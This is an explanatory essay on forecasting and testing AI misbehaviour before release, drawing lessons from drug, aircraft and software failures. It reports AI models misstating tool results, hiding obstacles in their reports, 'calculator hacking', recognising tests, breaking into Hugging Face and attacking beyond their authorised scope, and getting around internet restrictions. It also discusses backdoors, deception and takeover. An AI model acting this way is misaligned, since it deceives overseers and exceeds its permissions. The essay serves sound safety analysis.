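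Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true highest probability 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, starting from as few as 100 queries, the figure was 72%. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The researchers also report an average error of 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. Since most forecasts were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have had much larger errors than this average.

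Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full responses to each query and looked for a key term. Three times out of four, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

The forecasts assume that users' queries will resemble the test queries, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when they differ. A developer who measured only short conversations could not use the forecasts to predict behaviour in long ones. The method also works only if the rare failure is the extreme end of a risk that is already visible in other queries. It could not have predicted the Zune's leap-year fault, which caused no trouble on other days. The method may suit language models better,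 since many queries have a small but measurable chance of producing a bad answer. However, a fault triggered only by one unusual phrase would be more like the Zune's.

### Rerunning old conversations

Another way to make a test more realistic is to use past conversations with users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe such a method, developed at OpenAI, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the rate of each kind serves as the forecast of its rate after release. Once the model is released, the researchers grade real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecasts.

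The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. Williams and colleagues compared forecasts made by rerunning conversations with OpenAI's usual "Challenging Prompts" tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. When a behaviour's real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next, rerunning conversations predicted the direction of the change correctly in 92% of cases, while the usual tests did so in 54%.

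Those percentages represent 12 and 7 of only 13 cases. Three of the usual tests' six misses concerned extremist content, where the old and new models had both passed every prompt. The tests therefore showed no change, although the rate among real users changed each time. With smaller changes included, the scores were 20 and 16 out of 27.

Williams and colleagues also compared their forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the assumption that every rate would stay as it had been with GPT-5.2, and found no overall improvement (p = 0.66). Their forecasts did better for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Many rates barely changed, and for those the old rate was a very good forecast. But a developer who assumes no change will never predict that a new model will be worse, so their method can be useful even if it is no more accurate on average.

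| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for misstated tool results was excellent, and OpenAI could have used it to anticipate a threefold increase. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the rate would fall sharply, but it more than tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

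To find out why, the researchers reran GPT-5.4 on conversations that people had held with it. A perfectly realistic test would have produced the same rates as real use, but the rates differed for calculator hacking and most of the other large errors. The problem therefore lay mainly in the test environment rather than in the choice of conversations. Without the environment problem, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect a difference between the software they used to run the model and the software that serves ChatGPT, and say they have since corrected it. Ariane 5's engineers also made their tests less realistic when they used simulated guidance units instead of real ones.

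There are still few advance forecasts. Williams and colleagues registered predictions before GPT-5.4's release, then improved their method and revised the predictions after the release without looking at the results. They also found that an automated audit of rerun conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before it first appeared in GPT-5.1. That check was retrospective and covered one fairly common behaviour, so it provides little evidence about rarer ones.

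The method does help with a problem that drug and aircraft testers do not have. A metal joint responds to a load the same way in a test rig as in an aircraft, but a language model may behave differently if it detects a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to read records of its own work and decide whether each came from an evaluation. It classed at least 98.9% of the records in every group of traditional tests as evaluations, but only about 5% of real conversations. The rate for rerun conversations was much closer to that for real ones.

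In a rerun conversation, the new model adds only one reply to the old model's earlier ones. If the new model would gradually lead users in a different direction over 50 replies, a single reply may not show it. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments but saw no meaningful improvement. They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting the estimate for the bias. That would help if developers know which conversations are risky, but old conversations cannot reveal failures that depend on abilities the old model lacked.

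### Conflicting tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI used realistic simulation and tests based on past incidents before it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That summer, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI based a new evaluation on the incident to check whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra triggered about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

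The UK's AI Security Institute found the opposite in a different simulation. Astra carried out serious attacks outside its permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off during the institute's tests, and Astra may have acted differently because it recognised the simulation. Even so, a developer who had seen only the score of zero would have badly misjudged how Astra behaved in the other setting. OpenAI changed its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, to make the general point that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

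### The release that OpenAI cancelled

Later that September, OpenAI's internal tests did catch problems in GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned release in October. The model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and worse at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. It also sometimes tried to use outside tools when this might be unsafe. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on the difficulty of keeping a model within its limits without making it lazy. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less easily than its predecessor, but OpenAI decided that it was not reliable enough to release.

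This defect was easier to catch than GPT-4o's sycophancy because OpenAI was measuring the relevant behaviour and had an earlier model for comparison, and because the behaviour occurred often enough to appear in tests. The company also acted on the result, although the new model was better in other respects. Nobody can say how much harm the decision prevented, because, as with the Year 2000 repairs that people still argue about, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

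OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. By then the company had resumed training its most capable models after a pause, with their internet access cut off, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it follows people's intentions, but it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work and showed more signs of recognising tests, according to system card highlights repeated by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He argues that similar scores may mean developers are losing ground, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading. OpenAI therefore released GPT-6.2 Astra knowing that it was weak in how it reports its work, one of the two areas that had led the company to cancel GPT-6.1.

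## What the cases show about testing AI by trial and correction

OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o within days and wrote new tests after its long-running model evaded restrictions. Each time, staff saw a failure and corrected it, as aircraft builders do when a test airframe cracks. Researchers disagree about how far AI developers can rely on this method as their systems become more capable.

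### How the cycle can break

John Wentworth works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he argues that if developers can see a dangerous behaviour and try again, they will probably fix it. He concludes that people who want to prevent a catastrophe should concentrate on situations in which developers can't see the behaviour or can't try again.

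An organisation can hide problems while trying to remove them. Wentworth imagines an executive who pays programmers to reduce the error messages on his dashboard. The programmers stop the software from reporting errors, so it fails silently. He thinks developers do something similar when they train a model on people's ratings of its answers, because this rewards any mistake the raters overlook. The GPT-4o update is a fair example, although users noticed the problem within a weekend.

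People can also fail to ask the right question. In another of Wentworth's examples, somebody asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, finds that it works perfectly and publishes the plans without asking whether anyone could turn it into a bomb. The makers of Elixir Sulfanilamide similarly checked its flavour but not its toxicity. An AI could volunteer the warning, but its user might be unable to tell whether it was true. If one adviser told a medieval lord who had never seen gunpowder that it would explode, and another told him that making it would let him see distant places, he could not easily tell which was right.

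Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol. Lead made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory test would not have shown what low doses did to people over many years. He says a test would have had to run for decades on a large scale to reveal the harm, and that the public in effect took part in one.

He is right about the low doses, but leaded petrol was not simply a latent defect. Although its full harm was hard to foresee, people had good reason to look for it. Doctors already knew that lead was a poison, and several American workers died in 1924 while making the additive. A government committee found no good grounds for a ban in 1926 but asked for further studies as more people used the fuel. Industry paid for most of the research over the following decades.

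### A failure that nobody survives

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a stronger argument about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 10* defines the task as getting useful work from such a system reliably and without a catastrophe. While AI is too weak to kill everyone, developers can observe its failures and correct them. Once it is strong enough, a serious failure may leave nobody to correct it. Methods that developers have tested only on weaker systems must therefore work the first time on the stronger one. Yudkowsky had written more bluntly in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal".

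The book compares this to launching a rocket. Engineers can test a great deal on the ground, but they can adjust much less after liftoff.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, disputes the sharp division between before and after. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), he argues that AI abilities grow gradually and unevenly. Companies will give newer models longer tasks and more responsibility, and he expects any dangerous tendencies to cause visible accidents long before a model could kill everyone. Developers can learn from those accidents which safety methods keep working as models improve.

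A commenter on his essay replied that gradual growth does not remove the gap, because at some point developers must still rely on evidence from systems whose failures people could survive. This is true, but developers can learn from earlier failures even when a critical attempt has to succeed. Engineers have used what they learned from ground tests and earlier missions to send many working probes to other planets, where nobody can repair them.

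How much we can learn from the earlier failures depends on what changes at the critical attempt. Ariane 4's flights were good evidence about most of Ariane 5's guidance software, but Ariane 5 failed because one value had changed. For AI, the worrying change is that an attempt to take control could succeed. A model that expects to fail has less reason to try. Another participant in the discussion suggested that models might learn to hide harmful aims well before they were powerful enough to act on them. Researchers could then study only the less capable models that still revealed their aims, and these might differ from the dangerous ones in important ways.

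Barak thinks it very unlikely that several generations of models would hide their aims perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. But he accepts that people might see the warnings and explain them away. In that case, he says, humanity would have had many chances and missed them all. NASA explained away warnings about the Challenger seals. We cannot use past cases to estimate how often disasters come without warning and kill everyone, because nobody would be left to report them.

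### Whether careful correction could be enough

OpenAI cites its experience with the long-running model to support iterative deployment, in which a company releases a system, watches it and improves it. It found that when it improved the model's results on tests built from its earlier misbehaviour, the model behaved more safely in use. This finding is better evidence for the tests than a high score alone, but it covers only failures that staff had noticed.

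In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (2026), the blogger thezvi says that iteration can work if developers use failures to find the underlying problem, but that patching each new symptom leaves them "sitting on a time bomb". AECL's experience with the Therac-25 supports this. The machine kept injuring people after AECL redesigned its turntable switch. AECL eventually added a circuit that could stop an excessive pulse whatever software fault caused it.

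Max Harms considers a favourable case in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). Developers have an AI roughly equivalent to a thousand very clever people thinking fast, and they have trained it, imperfectly, to accept correction. They can read its reasoning, limit how many copies run and set traps to catch misbehaviour. Harms asks whether they could improve it step by step until it accepted correction reliably. He thinks the attempt would be reckless and would probably fail but, unlike Wentworth, he does not think anyone can be sure it would fail.

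Harms offers some rough guesses, which he intends to be on the high side. He gives a 25% chance that a sudden jump in ability would ruin the project, 50% that deception would, and 70% that confusion about the goal would. If these dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 11%.

The result depends heavily on the dangers being independent. The chance of success could be as high as 30% if they tended to occur together, or zero if they tended to occur in different circumstances.

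Wentworth replied that training rewards what a model says and does, not how it reaches its answer. A model rewarded for reporting its own bad intentions might learn to write convincing reports without checking whether it has any. He also thinks that when people measure a substitute for something they can't observe directly, they usually misunderstand how the two are related. De Havilland made this mistake with the Comet. It did not realise how much the overload had strengthened its test section against fatigue.

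But substitute measurements can work, as the QT interval has for dangerous heart rhythms. Researchers understand how the interval relates to those rhythms, and each study includes a drug already known to change the interval, so they can check that the test detects such changes.

AI researchers can copy this second precaution by planting a fault in a model. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) cites an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues planted harmful behaviour that appeared only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. Standard safety training did not remove it. Such experiments can expose a weak safeguard, but one that passes might still miss faults that arise naturally.

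### How AI resembles the older products

AI evaluations can leave out real conditions, as drug trials and aircraft tests have done. The Ariane 5 inquiry found the same omission in the tests of the guidance unit. OpenAI now says that test tasks should match those in real use in both length and kind. Developers can correct the omission for uses they already know about, but they cannot sample uses that nobody has invented yet.

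Combinations are at least as hard to test. If a model can use any of 30 tools, there are 435 pairs and about a billion possible sets. Other companies also retrain models for their own products, which can weaken the original safety training. Researchers can predict many drug interactions by checking a few liver enzymes, but AI researchers have no similarly short list of mechanisms that explains most harmful combinations.

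Rare harms add up over many conversations just as they do over many patients, but a popular model can reach large numbers sooner than a drug. Nearly two million Americans took troglitazone in about three years, whereas people may have a billion conversations with a model in much less time. Developers therefore have less time to notice a rare fault before it harms many people.

A good record in one setting can also mislead people about another. The Therac-20's interlocks concealed its software fault, and a person who approves each of an AI agent's actions may likewise conceal the agent's faults. A company that later removes the approval step cannot tell from the earlier record how the agent will behave without it.

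### How AI differs

A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it from everyone within days, and sometimes within minutes. A drug in millions of medicine cabinets or an airbag inflator in millions of cars is much harder to recall. But once a company has released a model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies. Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo what it has already done, such as publishing a dangerous method.

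Developers can also run thousands of identical copies at once. Patients differ, and so do metal parts made from the same drawings, which is why testing one Comet section revealed little about the rest of the fleet. Copies of a model don't vary in this way if they receive the same instructions and tools. But they also share every defect, so one unusual event can make many of them fail together, as could happen with the control units on the Boeing 787.

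Logs may be the most useful difference. A drug regulator rarely knows how many people took a drug or what happened to most of them, but an AI company can count conversations and read the exact words that preceded a failure. Logs help only if somebody examines them, and Knight Capital's staff ignored their warning emails. Logs also don't record harms that happen outside the conversation, such as when a patient follows bad advice.

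Unlike a drug in a trial, an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. This weakens the case for simply running more tests, because a million artificial prompts may all contain the same signs that they are tests.

### Unseen defects and discounted evidence

The cases call for different remedies, depending on what evidence people had before most of the harm.

| Case | Evidence before most of the harm | What could have reduced it |
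|---|---|---|
| DES and cancer | None until the daughters grew up | Not prescribing a drug that did not prevent miscarriage |
| Ohio alarm failure, 2003 | None known in three million hours of use | A separate check that the alarms were working |
| Ariane 5 | None, though one realistic test would have produced it | That test, or a backup with different software |
| Sorivudine and tegafur | Three deaths in trials | A rat study before approval |
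| Patriot clock error | Israeli measurements | An order to restart every 20 hours |
| Takata inflators | Ruptures in the company's tests | Independent tests reported to carmakers |

Developers can limit the damage a defect might do even if nobody has seen it yet. They can restrict what a system has permission to do, add safeguards that don't depend on it behaving well, and keep a way to shut it down. They can also look for untested conditions, but they should not assume they have found them all. The persistence of OpenAI's long-running model was a defect that nobody had seen beforehand.

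Once somebody has seen a defect, the company needs people who are required to act on the evidence. More tests would not have helped Takata's customers while the company was falsifying the results. A company can decide before a test which results will stop a release, and let someone outside the product team enforce that decision. It can also combine results from different teams and protect staff who report bad news.

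Weak warnings are harder to act on because most of them are false alarms. Suppose 5 of a company's 100 updates have a serious defect, and expert testers express doubts about 4 of those 5 but also about 19 of the 95 sound updates. Only 4 of the 23 updates they doubted, or 17%, are defective. Blocking all 23 would hold back 19 sound updates, but ignoring the doubts would release 4 with serious defects. The sensible response is usually a short test aimed at the specific doubt. OpenAI could have run one when testers said that GPT-4o felt slightly off, as could Bayer after its first reports about cerivastatin and gemfibrozil.

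### Releasing in stages

Staged release can help with unseen defects if each stage lasts long enough. Suppose people have 100 million conversations a day with a model, one in a million causes serious harm, and people report 6% of these cases, about the share of adverse drug reactions that reaches regulators. The chance of at least one report reaches 95% after about 50 cases, however rare the harm is, because 0.94⁵⁰ is roughly 0.05. Suppose the company then takes four days after the first report to confirm the problem and withdraw the model.

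| | Release to everyone | Release to 1% first |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases a day | 100 | 1 |
| Time until 50 cases | Half a day | 50 days |
| Cases during the next four days | 400 | 4 |
| Total | 450 | 54 |

The small release prevents nearly 90% of the harm, but only if the company waits. If it widens access after a week, about seven cases will have occurred, with only a 35% chance that anyone has reported one. Better monitoring would shorten the wait, because the company would not depend on users to notice the problem.

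Staged release also requires that the early users resemble the later ones and that the company interpret their reactions correctly, which OpenAI failed to do with GPT-4o. A stage lasting a few months would not reveal a harm as delayed as the cancers from DES. Staged release is the wrong safeguard if even one case of the harm would be intolerable, as with the failure that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

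### Reporting harm from AI

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting system for AI based on those for drugs, vehicles, aviation and computer security. Developers would have to report a narrow set of severe events, such as security breaches and failures that endanger people. Users and other companies could report less serious problems voluntarily. Keeping the mandatory set narrow should prevent regulators from receiving more reports than they can investigate, and regulators could widen it later.

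Companies may hide failures if reports expose them to lawsuits or penalties. Gailmard and colleagues therefore suggest legal protection for companies that report promptly and honestly, unless they were wilfully negligent. American aviation has a voluntary scheme that protects people from some penalties if they report safety problems. Such protection makes an honest company more likely to share an embarrassing result. It would have less effect on a company like Takata, so regulators would also need the power to inspect records.

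Gailmard and colleagues point out that regulators would also need to know how often people use the system, the kind of figure the Yellow Card scheme lacks. AI companies already have much of this information in their logs, and a rule could require them to share it.

A harder problem is that the person affected has to recognise the harm. The hospital in Sheffield gave women wrong risk estimates for months because the numbers looked plausible, and a chatbot's wrong answer can look just as plausible. Reports would also be unlikely to reveal a small increase in a common problem such as depression, for the same reason that doctors seldom report heart attacks as drug reactions.

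### Layers that fail together

Many AI developers hope that several imperfect safeguards will be strong enough together. Dung and Mai point out that this depends on the safeguards failing independently, but the failures in Knight and Leveson's 27 programs were not independent.

To see which methods might fail together, they compared seven training and design methods with seven conditions that could defeat them. Three of the methods are cheap to use with current models. Developers can train a model on people's ratings, on another model's ratings, or on the judgements of a less capable supervisor. Dung and Mai think that five conditions threaten the method based on people's ratings:

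- The model's abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- The model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' aims.
- Training on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes the model misbehave much more widely.
- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.
- The model applies its safety training in dangerous ways in new situations.

The same five also threaten the other two cheap methods, so adding them may provide much less protection than the number of layers suggests.

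Other combinations look better. In AI debate, two models argue before a human judge, who may expose a deceptive one. In representation engineering, researchers find and change patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. Dung and Mai think these two methods have mostly different weaknesses, although both depend on the model applying its training safely in new situations. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

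Dung and Mai acknowledge that these comparisons are judgements rather than measurements. Two methods that share a possible weakness may not fail on the same occasion, so nobody can calculate a joint failure rate from them. The comparisons also leave out monitoring and safety tests. The Therac-25's pulse detector suggests why such outside safeguards are worth having. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be a simple program that limits its spending or network access. The agent must not be able to change or get around that program, and OpenAI's models have got around restrictions on their internet access.

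### Whether product safety is the wrong model

Rick Korzekwa objects to borrowing from the older fields at all. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (2023), he describes an approach in which a company builds a product, tests it, and either releases it or sends it back for more work. That approach assumes that most harm comes after release and that tests can reliably identify a dangerous product. He thinks both assumptions fail for advanced AI.

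In one of his examples, researchers used people's judgements of what they saw to train a simulated robot to grasp an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping the object. A more capable system could pass a test in ways that people would not understand. Korzekwa also argues that such a system could escape or seek influence while its developers were still testing it. The break-in at Hugging Face supports this concern, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test.

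This is a strong objection to checking an AI system only at release, but a weaker one to drug regulation as it exists today. After Merrell's thalidomide programme, Congress tightened the rules for trials as well as sales. American companies must now provide safety data, usually including animal tests, before they give a drug to the first volunteer. A similar rule for AI could require a developer to show that its security was adequate before training or testing a more capable model, and to stop if the model exceeded agreed limits.

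Korzekwa accepts that rules like those for product safety may be useful as part of a wider set, especially early on. But drug companies can provide useful safety data before human trials because tests on animals and cells give some evidence about people. AI regulators would need an equally informative test that developers could run safely on a less capable model, and researchers have not yet shown that they have one for the most dangerous behaviours.
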